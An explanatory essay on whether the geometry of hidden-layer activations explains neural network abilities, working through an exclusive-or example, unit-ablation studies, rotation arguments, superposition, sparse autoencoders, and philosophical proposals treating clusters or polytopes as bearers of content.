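# Does the arrangement of hidden-layer activations explain what neural networks can do?

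## Hidden layers, activation space and linear separability

An artificial neural network is a computing system in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. One or more hidden layers lie between the input units and the output units. Training, rather than a designer, determines their activity. Researchers agree that hidden layers greatly extend what a network can do, but disagree about why. Some point to single units that each respond to one meaningful feature of the input. Others hold that it is enough for flat boundaries to separate the activity produced by different categories, because a later layer can then sort it. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005), O'Brien and Opie build on the work of the philosopher Paul Churchland and point instead to a resemblance between the patterns of activity, taken together, and the things the network was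 trained on.

### Units, layers and training

Each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every number that arrives from the previous layer by the weight of the connection carrying it, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function, f:

activation = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) mentions two common choices for f. The sigmoid maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so that f(z) = max(0, z). Both make the relation between input and output nonlinear, and the exclusive-or example below depends on that nonlinearity.

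In a feedforward network, numbers travel only from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer. All the units compute much the same simple function, so differences in ability must come mainly from the weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out.

All but the smallest networks learn those weights from examples, usually by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers, such as photographs of faces labelled with each person's sex. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that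 would have reduced the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network may give the right answers, including for faces that were not among the examples.

A network's designer decides what the input and output units represent. For example, each input unit might represent the brightness of one pixel, and two output units might represent "male" and "female". Hidden-layer activations have no meaning assigned in advance, because training alone produces them. According to Townsend, this is why analyses of simple networks concentrate on the hidden layer.

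A network's weights determine everything it does, but networks with the same skill can end up with very different weights. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to sort light spectra into colour categories, all with close to 100% accuracy, and correlated the weights leading into the hidden layer for all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations scattered around zero. Some of that scatter may arise because training doesn't determine which hidden unit ends up with which job, so two networks with the same weights in a different order could correlate poorly. Either way, comparing the weights directly reveals little about what the networks have in common.

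### Activity as a point in space

The colour-sorting network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell designed in 2000 has 61 input units, one for each wavelength from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 5. Each input unit receives the amount of light that a surface reflects at its wavelength. The input units feed three hidden units, which feed five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple.

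When the network processes a spectrum, its three hidden units produce three values, perhaps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, which form the activation pattern for that spectrum. These values are also the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, a three-dimensional space with one axis per hidden unit. The 523 spectra in the data set give 523 points. A layer with 256 units has a 256-dimensional activation space, which can't be drawn, but the same formula gives the distance between two points as in three dimensions.

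Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, put the same data into a table with one row per unit and one column per input. Each row shows how one unit responds to all the inputs, and each column is the activation pattern for one input. People who study single units and people who study whole patterns are therefore often looking at the same numbers, either by row or by column.

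The arrangement of a layer is the full set of distances among its activation patterns, regardless of their absolute positions. Renumbering the hidden units or rotating the whole cloud of points leaves every distance unchanged. Arrangements can therefore be compared across networks whose individual units do not match up, even if the networks have different numbers of hidden units.

Linear separability is a less demanding property. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some flat boundary divides them (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). An output unit divides hidden patterns with this kind of boundary. Its weighted sum, v1·h1 + v2·h2 + … + b, equals zero along a flat surface and is positive on one side and negative on the other. If a positive sum counts as "yes", every hidden pattern that leads to "yes" lies on one side of the surface. A network that sorts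 its inputs without error must therefore have linearly separable patterns in its last hidden layer. As this implies, O'Brien and Opie found that planes could divide the regions belonging to the different colours in each of their own versions of the colour network.

### The exclusive-or example

Exclusive-or is the smallest task that needs a hidden layer. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Plotted on a plane, the four possible inputs form the corners of a square. The two corners that require a 1 are diagonally opposite, and so are the two that require a 0.

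No line can separate the two pairs. Mukund (2026), in *Lecture 18*, gives a short proof and credits the observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. Suppose some sum u·x1 + v·x2 + b separated them, with high values for "1" and low values for "0". When x2 is 0, switching x1 on must raise the sum, so u must be positive. When x2 is 1, switching x1 on must lower the sum, so u must also be negative, which is a contradiction.

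Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams note in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that networks without hidden units tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs. This makes exclusive-or difficult for them, because inputs that differ in one place need different outputs, while inputs that differ in both places need the same output.

Two hidden units solve the problem. The weights here are those in a lecture from Wellesley College:

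h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Both hidden units are ReLUs, although for h1 the function changes nothing, because the sum of the inputs is never negative.

| x1 | x2 | Required output | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the four corners of the square to only three points in activation space: (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both map to (1,0), so a line can now separate them from the other two inputs, which no line could do in the original square. One such line is h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5. The left-hand side equals 1 at (1,0), above the threshold of 0.5, and 0 at both (0,0) and (2,1), below it. All three points are about 0.22 from the line.

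The bend in h2 makes the three points linearly separable. If h2 were x1 + x2 − 1, without the max, the input (0,0) would land on (0,−1). The three points would then fall on one straight line with (1,0) in the middle, and no straight boundary could separate the middle point from the other two. Mukund shows by substitution that, in general, a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so adding layers of purely linear units doesn't expand what a network can compute.

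Each side of the dispute can find support in this toy network. A defender of single units can say that h1 counts the active inputs and h2 detects when both are active. A defender of separable regions can point to the separating line. The distances are slightly awkward for anyone interested in the arrangement, because (0,0) and (2,1) require the same output but are the farthest apart, at about 2.24. Each is nearer to (1,0), which requires the other output, at distances of 1 and about 1.41. Patterns can therefore be separable even when inputs that share an answer don't lie close together. The arrangement does follow the number of active inputs, with the point for one active input between those for zero and two.

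### Two kinds of resemblance

Whether an arrangement resembles a task depends on the kind of resemblance meant. O'Brien and Opie adapt a distinction from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In first-order resemblance, two things share a property, as a paint sample and a wall do when both are the same green. This kind of resemblance cannot generally connect brain states or hidden layers to the world, because nothing in a brain has to turn green when a person sees a lawn.

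In second-order resemblance, the relations among one set of things mirror the relations among another set, though the things themselves may have nothing in common. O'Brien and Opie's example is a mercury thermometer, in which longer columns go with warmer air and equal steps in length go with equal steps in temperature. The mercury also takes on the temperature of the air, which is a first-order resemblance, but people read the length. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley contrasts this with a digital thermometer, where a rise in temperature changes the string of symbols but need not increase any physical quantity in the display.

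A map works the way the mercury does, but it represents more relations at once. If a map of three towns is accurate, the two towns closest together have the two dots closest together, and a town that lies between two others has its dot between theirs, even though the dots look nothing like towns.

In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping from one set to another that preserves relations, so that whenever a relation holds among members of the first set, a corresponding relation holds among their counterparts in the second. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that pairs the members of the two sets one to one, with none left over, and preserves the relations in both directions. The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, so the mapping from inputs to hidden patterns cannot be an isomorphism. The mapping still preserves one relation, since an input with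 more active places always gets a higher h1.

O'Brien and Opie avoid the word "isomorphism" because they think it is too strong a requirement. They use structural resemblance instead, which holds when the physical relations among one set of objects preserve some aspects of how another set is organised. It matters to them that these relations are physical. An activation pattern in a brain is a pattern of firing, so distances in activation space describe physical similarities and differences. Most artificial networks are simulated on digital computers, where the distances hold among stored numbers, so the claim needs more care for them. Because only some aspects of the organisation have to be preserved, structural resemblance is easier to find than isomorphism, and also easier to find by accident.

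### Reading, using and representing

Much of the argument about hidden layers goes wrong by conflating what an observer can decode from a layer, what later processing depends on, and what the layer's states represent. The exclusive-or network is simple enough to distinguish the three.

The value of h1 is enough to determine exactly how many inputs were active (none, one or two). No analysis of h1 can distinguish (0,1) from (1,0), because the hidden layer gives both inputs the same activations. In larger networks, researchers usually find out what information is readable from the hidden activity by fitting a separate classifier to it and measuring how well that classifier performs.

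The network's output is 0 at both (0,0) and (2,1), so the difference between no active inputs and two, which the observer can easily read, does not affect the result. More generally, moving any hidden pattern two steps along h1 and one step along h2 leaves h1 − 2·h2 unchanged. Ostojic and Fusi call such directions output-null. By contrast, moving one step along h1 alone changes a 0 to a 1. When there are too many weights to follow by eye, recordings alone cannot show which directions affect the output, and finding out requires altering the activity and observing the result. Which directions matter also depends on the units downstream. If a second output unit responded to h2, the difference between (0,0) and (2,1) would affect the output, even though the hidden layer had not changed.

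Richer models also show a difference between the information a researcher can read from a network's activations and the information the network uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes networks that encode a sentence such as "John loves Mary" as one pattern spread over many units. A researcher can recover the separate words from the pattern, but the network can process the sentence correctly without recovering them.

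A state can carry information, and even affect what happens next, without representing, or standing for, anything. Rumelhart and his co-authors wrote in 1986 that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", and researchers have talked this way ever since, but whether "represent" is the right word is open to dispute. Artiga (2026) describes a view, held by O'Brien and Opie among many others, that exploiting a correspondence is one of the key features that make a mechanism a clear case of representation. By that standard, the value of h1 does not represent the difference between no active inputs and two, at least in the network with a single output, because nothing there exploits the difference. The philosopher William Ramsey went further in 1997, arguing that although people can attribute symbolic representations to neural networks, these attributions play no part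 in a legitimate explanation of what the networks do. Daniel Haybron replied in 2000 that even networks quite unlike symbol-processing computers leave ample room for representations that explain something.

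## The view that individual units do the explaining

The case for single units starts from the fact that each hidden unit adds a separate term to an output unit's weighted sum, so we can calculate how much each one contributed to an answer. Suppose that each hidden unit also stands for one feature of the input, such as fur, wheels or a curved edge. An activation pattern then represents the sum of these features, each in proportion to its unit's activity. The network would output "dog" because its fur and snout units are highly active and its wheel unit is not.

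Explanations based on individual units help to explain how a network copes with new inputs, because twenty units that are each on or off can mark about a million combinations of features, including combinations that never came up in training. They also help a researcher find the source of an error. If the network mistakes a furry slipper for a dog, the researcher can start by checking the unit that responds to fur.

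In some early examples, from 1989, Churchland reads activation space this way. Townsend reproduces one, a colour space in which each axis codes for a range of wavelengths and a colour is defined by its position on all the axes. The properties assigned to the axes are called microfeatures. On this reading, two patterns have the same content only if every unit has the same value in both.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

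Researchers can look for a unit's feature by collecting the inputs that excite it most, or by generating an image that drives its activity as high as possible. Most of this work has used convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which slide small filters across the picture. Researchers generally count the map of one filter's responses as one unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that images found in these ways show units in lower layers detecting textures and shapes, and units in higher layers detecting things like dog heads and bicycle wheels.

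Bau and colleagues quantified these impressions in 2017 with a method called Network Dissection. It uses images in which people have marked the regions that show each of about 1,200 visual concepts. A unit's score for a concept is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds, so a perfect detector would score 1. They also found that units matched concepts more closely than random directions in activation space did, which matters for the rotation argument below.

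The best-known unit in a language network is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. They had trained the network only to predict text, yet one unit tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed this unit, with equivocal effects on performance, according to Leavitt and Morcos in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). The unit's activation indicated sentiment, but the network did not clearly depend on it. Other units are hard to label neatly. In the face-recognition network that Churchland discussed in the 1990s, the hidden units' preferred images look like blurred whole faces.

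### Removing units

If single units carry the explanation, removing one that stands for something important should do damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection. They first scored how strongly each unit favoured one class:

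selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activity for all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit in turn by holding its activity at zero for every input, and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

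A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much harm removing it did. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

In a related experiment, Morcos and colleagues removed units cumulatively. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on a few units seems to go with memorising examples, which counts against the view that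 single units hold what a network has learned about its task.

Zhou and colleagues replied that average accuracy hides what a unit does. They trained AlexNet, an image network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. When removed, more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one kind of place.

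The worst result among 365 classes will sometimes look dramatic by chance, so the control experiment is important. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. This erases a random direction, to which many units contribute a little. Erasing random directions did less damage to particular classes than erasing units, so the units were special to some degree. The damage also grew as more of a class's important units were removed. Removing the top five lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing a random set made almost no difference.

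Ablation has two weaknesses that affect both studies. If several units do the same job, removing one reveals little, and the test only measures what happens to a network that has already learned to work with the unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training, adding a term to the objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity so that they could raise or lower it across the whole network.

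In a network for CIFAR-10, reducing average class selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%. In another network, for a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. The penalty used to lower selectivity in single units also suppressed it in combinations of units, so it had not simply shifted there. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from results like these that class selectivity may be a "red herring".

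These results are strong evidence against class detectors, such as a unit that represents "bedroom", but weaker evidence against feature detectors. A wheel unit helps to identify cars, buses and bicycles, so it scores low on selectivity for any one class, but it would still support the view that single units explain what a network can do. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. The ablation results still support a modest version of the view, that some units make a specific and predictable contribution, though how much a network relies on those units depends on how people train it. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, spread class information more widely across the layer.

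### The objection from different networks

In 1992 and 1996, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised a problem that no ablation study could settle. Two people can both think that snow is white even though no two brains have the same wiring or patterns of activity, and a theory of content has to allow for this. If the axes of activation space determine a pattern's content, two networks can share content only if their axes stand for the same properties. To tell whether they do, someone would first have to establish which property each unit in each network stands for.

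Even a complete set of labels wouldn't be enough. A network with three hidden units might produce the pattern (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), and a network with four might produce (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The patterns have different numbers of elements, so they cannot match on every axis. The two networks would therefore never share any content, even if they sorted every input in the same way. The objection applies to ordinary cases, since researchers choose the size of a hidden layer largely for convenience.

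A defender could answer that units in different networks may still do comparable jobs, and there is some evidence for this. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from five different random starts and fitted a simple classifier to the units of three of the networks, using the concepts and classes that each unit responded to. They then used the classifier to predict, for each unit in the other two networks, which of the 365 classes would be harmed most by removing it. The predictions were right about 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. What a unit responds to therefore has some of the same consequences from one network to the next. But all five networks had the same design and number of units, so the result doesn't help with the harder case that Fodor and Lepore describe.

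The philosopher Nicholas Shea added in 2007 that microfeatures make content too fine-grained. As Townsend reports the argument, on this view any difference in any unit's activity, however small, changes what the pattern represents. Two photographs of the same red apple would almost never produce patterns with the same content, even if the network treats them identically. Shea also saw no reason why the dimensions that matter to a task should correspond to individual units. A network can perform a task with two relevant dimensions using a layer of three units or of fifty.

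In 1998, Churchland stopped tying content to the axes of activation space and tied it instead to the positions of activation patterns relative to one another. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, then addressed the fallback position he relied on, that similarity of meaning is enough if nobody can say what sameness of meaning is.

### Rotating the hidden layer

A piece of geometry makes the trouble with axes more precise. In the exclusive-or network, h1 counts the active inputs and h2 detects when both are active. Now rotate its activation space by 45 degrees. Each hidden pattern gets two new coordinates:

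g1 = (h1 − h2) / √2

g2 = (h1 + h2) / √2

The output weights have to rotate as well, from (1, −2) to about (2.12, −0.71).

| Active inputs | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 | h1 − 2·h2 | 2.12·g1 − 0.71·g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is the same as before, and so is every distance, as with any rotation. But neither unit means what it used to. The detector for "both" has gone, and g1 now signals "at least one". The same thing works in any number of dimensions, because rotating two lists of numbers together leaves the sum of their products unchanged. If R is a rotation, then

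(R·v)·(R·h) = v·h

for any weights v and any hidden pattern h. Two layers can agree on every output and every distance while disagreeing about the meaning of every unit, which makes it hard to see how the meanings of the units could be what explains the outputs.

Defenders of this view reply that the rotated layer is only a redescription, and that an ordinary network could not produce it. Rotating before the ReLU activation function gives a different result from rotating after it. When both inputs are 0, the weighted sums in the exclusive-or network are 0 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 0. Rotating the incoming weights to build the rotated network would change the sums to 0.71 and −0.71. The ReLU would turn these into 0.71 and 0, and the final output would be 1.5 when it should be 0.

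No other choice of incoming weights would let a single ReLU unit reproduce g1. The unit would have to output 0.71 for (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Because switching on a second input would then add nothing, both weights would have to be zero. The unit would therefore also output 0.71 for (0,0), where g1 is 0.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the general result, which dates back to the early 1990s. If a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, very few linear changes to the layer have the same effect whether they are made before or after the function. Reordering the units always does, but rotating the layer's activations generally does not. With ReLUs, multiplying a unit's activity by a positive number also has the same effect either way, and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same number cancels the change. Many language models, including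 Llama and Gemma, have layers in which hidden activities multiply one another, and the permitted changes there are also limited to reordering and rescaling the units. Researchers call the axes that a network's design singles out in this way a privileged basis.

The rotation argument does hold in full for a different kind of network. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, describes activation functions that change the length of a whole activation pattern and leave its direction alone:

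f(x) = σ(‖x‖)·x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the pattern x, and σ is a nonlinear function of that length. The activation function treats all directions alike, so rotating a pattern before applying it gives the same result as rotating afterward. A researcher can therefore rotate a layer and adjust the weights on either side without changing what the network computes. Bird uses this to rewrite the network so that each unit in one layer connects to only one unit in the next. Whoever writes down the weights of such a network can therefore choose what counts as a unit.

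### Activation functions that favour the axes

A privileged basis shows that the axes can matter to the computation. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether activation patterns line up with those axes by changing only the activation function. The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer, here 18 units wide. Some used the common tanh function, which squeezes each unit's value separately into the range from −1 to 1. The others used a version that squeezes only the length of the whole pattern. The two functions give the same output only when the pattern lies along an axis.

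With the ordinary tanh, the activation patterns produced by photographs formed narrow, dense beams during training. Many of the beams lay along the axes, and others lay on the diagonals between them. With the rotation-symmetric tanh, the patterns stayed spread out much more smoothly. Bird plotted the patterns that fell close to the planes between pairs of axes. During training, their number rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the ordinary networks but stayed near 2,000 in the others. A variant of the ReLU gave similar results. The activation function acted only after the layer that Bird examined, so it could not have grouped the patterns directly, and training must have moved them.

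*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that when new activation functions favoured a different set of directions, the activation patterns gathered around those directions and no longer around the units.

These are small networks, and much of the evidence comes from density plots, so it isn't certain that the effect is as strong in large models. Even so, the results help the unit view by explaining why researchers keep finding meaningful units when meaning could lie in so many other directions. But the groups appeared because of the designer's choice of function, whatever the task, so a tidy set of units may partly reflect that choice and may reveal little about the features the task contains. Bird also gives preliminary evidence that the grouping goes with less accurate reconstruction. And a beam along a diagonal corresponds to two units that are active together, which already departs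 from one unit per feature.

### More features than units

Even if the axes are special, there may be too few of them. A layer with 512 units has 512 axes, but ordinary text involves far more than 512 features worth tracking. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Three features can fit into two units if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

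A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the hidden pattern by that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1. The readings for B and C would be −0.5, but the ReLU turns them into 0, so all three readings are exactly right. If A and B are both present, the hidden pattern is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But individual units are poor indicators of which feature is present. A value of −0.5 on the first unit could mean B or C, and only the second unit's value distinguishes them.

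Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. When features occurred often, a network with two hidden units kept the two most important of five features and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. This may explain why so many units in language models respond to several unrelated things. In Bird's 2025 results, however, the sharply separate directions that look like superposition appeared mainly in networks with unit-by-unit activation functions, so some of what researchers call superposition may also depend on that design choice.

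If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need some way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the activation patterns of the first. It turns each pattern h into a longer list of feature activities f, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W·h + c)

h′ = D·f + d

error = ‖h − h′‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + …)

The first part of the error penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily, so the error is lowest when the autoencoder reconstructs each pattern well from only a few active features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 units in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024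 other researchers at the company extracted millions of features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they artificially increased the activity of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Results in 2025 were more mixed. Anthropic used a related method to trace chains of features through a model as it worked out an answer, but its researchers said it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers fitted to the raw activations were better than sparse-autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests, particularly requests unlike those in the training data. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Some structures in language models also seem to be curves, which are awkward to describe as a list of separate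 directions. Researchers have continued to look for better axes. For networks with rotation-symmetric activation functions, Bird proposed in 2026 to find them with independent component analysis, an older technique that looks for directions whose values vary independently of one another.

Sparse autoencoders keep part of the unit view. They still treat a pattern's content as a sum of features, and researchers still test a feature by finding what excites it and by changing its activity. But the features no longer belong to the network's own units, and the method doesn't need those units to be special. Rotating all of a layer's activation patterns would rotate the directions in D and leave the features and the error unchanged. The features a sparse autoencoder can find therefore depend on how the patterns are arranged, not on the axes. This brings the method considerably closer to the views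 that explain networks by whole patterns.

Fodor and Lepore's objection, which asked how two different networks could share the same features, also applies in a new form to a single layer of one network, because different autoencoders can find different features in it. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the size the researcher chose. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that changing only the random starting weights also changes which features are found. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across the different starts.

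## The view that separable regions explain categorisation

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders still try to find what each direction in activation space represents. Someone who only wants to know how a network categorises its inputs can instead look at where the activation patterns for each category lie.

O'Brien and Opie call this explanation the conventional story. Training adjusts the weights until each category has its own region of activation space, with flat boundaries between the regions. The output layer then only has to detect which region a pattern falls in. In the colour network, a red surface produces a pattern in the red region, and the output unit for red switches on. No hidden unit has to stand for anything, and it doesn't matter whether the red region lies beside the purple one or on the far side of the green one.

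### What an output unit responds to

The case for this story rests on the arithmetic of a single output unit:

output = f(v·h + b)

Here h is the hidden pattern, v is the list of weights leading to the output unit, and b is the bias. Dividing the weighted sum, v·h + b, by the length of the weight list, ‖v‖, gives a pattern's distance from the unit's flat boundary, with a plus or minus sign for the side it lies on:

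d = (v·h + b) / ‖v‖

output = f(‖v‖·d)

After training, ‖v‖ is the same for every input, so the output varies only with the pattern's signed distance from the boundary.

This leaves out a lot, as the exclusive-or network shows. Its two most distant patterns, (0,0) and (2,1), both lie at a signed distance of −0.22 from the output unit's decision boundary, so the unit gives the same output for both.

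Networks with many categories usually have one output unit per category and take the most active unit's category as the answer. The boundary between red and green is then the set of patterns for which those two units have equal weighted sums, which is also a flat surface. Knowing which region a pattern falls in is enough for the readout only when the desired answer is a single category. If five output units read from three hidden units, their weighted sums give five signed distances, which are usually enough to work out exactly where the pattern was.

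Any network that sorts its inputs without error must have separable activation patterns, so the conventional explanation applies to all such networks. These include the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, which had to separate their training images but learned nothing that could help with new ones. Separable training patterns are therefore not enough to explain why a network can categorise inputs it was not trained on.

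### Clusters as the bearers of content

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, took up this problem by asking which states of a network carry content in the first place. Townsend quotes the four requirements that he set for an answer:

- It should pick out a property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task.
- It should abstract away from particular weights and activation patterns.
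- Different networks trained on the same task should be able to share the property.
- It should help to explain why the network goes on giving correct answers for inputs outside the training set.

A full list of the weights fails the second and third requirements. Interpretations that give each unit its own meaning have trouble meeting the third, as Fodor and Lepore argued. Separability alone does well on the first three requirements but not on the fourth.

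Shea's candidate is the cluster. His fullest available statement of the idea is in his earlier doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003). A researcher collects the hidden-layer patterns for all the inputs that a trained network classifies correctly. These patterns tend to fall into groups whose members are close together compared with the overall size of the space that the patterns fill. Each group marks out a region, which may have vague edges, and that region is the vehicle, the thing that has content.

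Closeness matters because the weights leading out of the hidden layer are the same for every input, so two nearby patterns have nearly the same effect on the next layer. If two patterns lie a distance r apart, their signed distances from any boundary can differ by at most r. But patterns with similar signed distances from a boundary need not be close together, as (0,0) and (2,1) in the exclusive-or network show. Shea would presumably count those two patterns as separate clusters, one for no active inputs and the other for two active inputs.

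Clusters can therefore mark distinctions that the output layer does not mark. Shea's main example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. They paired each hidden-layer pattern with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and so on until they had a tree. The tree split broadly into vowels and consonants, a distinction the network made as an intermediate step in producing individual sounds.

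The proposal also offers a reply to Fodor and Lepore. Two networks share a cluster if the same inputs activate it in both, whatever the size of their hidden layers. They can share one cluster without sharing the rest. Shea holds that a cluster stands for the class with which it is most strongly associated.

Suppose the colour network receives the spectrum of a leaf, which matches none of the 523 spectra in its data set. The raw spectrum may not be separable from those of things of other colours. But if the leaf's hidden pattern lands in the green cluster, the rest of the network processes it as it did the greens in training and outputs "green". In the exclusive-or network, every pattern is about 0.22 from the boundary, so any new pattern closer than that to an old one gets the same answer.

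In his thesis, Shea makes this explanation depend on two conditions. The network must carry out the same operations on the new input as on the old ones, and the new input must have some task-relevant property that makes those operations give the right result again. Much of the explanation depends on the second condition. A cluster explains why a pattern that falls among the greens leads to the answer "green", but not why the leaf produced a pattern there. That depends on the weights leading into the hidden layer and on what the leaf's spectrum has in common with those of the green samples.

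As Townsend reports, Shea holds that a cluster's relations to other clusters do not determine its content, so two networks with the same clusters in different places would have the same contents. He disagrees with O'Brien and Opie on this point, though his later work gives relations among states a role when a system exploits them. His own example complicates the position. The vowel cluster in NETtalk is made up of smaller clusters. Cutting the clustering tree near its root gives two vehicles, and cutting it near the tips gives dozens. If the large and small clusters all have content, then how near the small clusters are to one another helps determine what the vehicles are, even if it plays no further part in what they mean.

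Activations in real hidden layers are also less clearly separated than the two groups in Shea's illustration. Townsend trained networks with two or three hidden units to sort spectra into five colours, and plotted the hidden-layer activations. They were concentrated along the edges and corners of activation space, and some neighbouring groups had no substantial gap between them. Where there is no such gap, the number of clusters depends partly on the clustering method.

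### Polytopes cut by the output equations

Feraz Azhar's proposal avoids that difficulty by letting the network's own weights draw the boundaries. A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a polygon in two dimensions. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposes that the polytopes in a hidden layer's activation space are what carry content. Townsend illustrates the idea with two hidden units and one output unit:

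output = tanh(2·h1 + 3·h2 + 0.3)

If the designer counts positive outputs as one class and negative outputs as the other, the line 2·h1 + 3·h2 = −0.3 divides the plane into two polytopes, one for each class. The designer can instead set two thresholds, one above zero and one below, which leaves a strip between the polytopes where the input counts as neither class.

Each additional output unit adds a cut. The colour network's five output units can cut its three-dimensional activation space into as many as 26 pieces. Exactly one colour unit is on in at most five of those pieces. In the rest, either no unit is on or several are.

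A polytope's exact boundaries don't determine what it stands for, because networks make mistakes. If a region stood for whatever lands in it, a network that put a red surface in the green region would not be making a mistake, because the region would mean "green, or this particular red". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To solve it, Azhar uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

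For a class x and a polytope y, the quantity is

p(x,y) · log2( p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

The numerator is the proportion of inputs that belong to the class and also land in the polytope. The denominator is the proportion expected if class and polytope were independent. The result is positive when the two occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often. Townsend and Azhar call it pointwise mutual information, although that name usually refers to the logarithm alone. The values for all pairs add up to the total mutual information. A polytope's content is the class with the highest value for that polytope.

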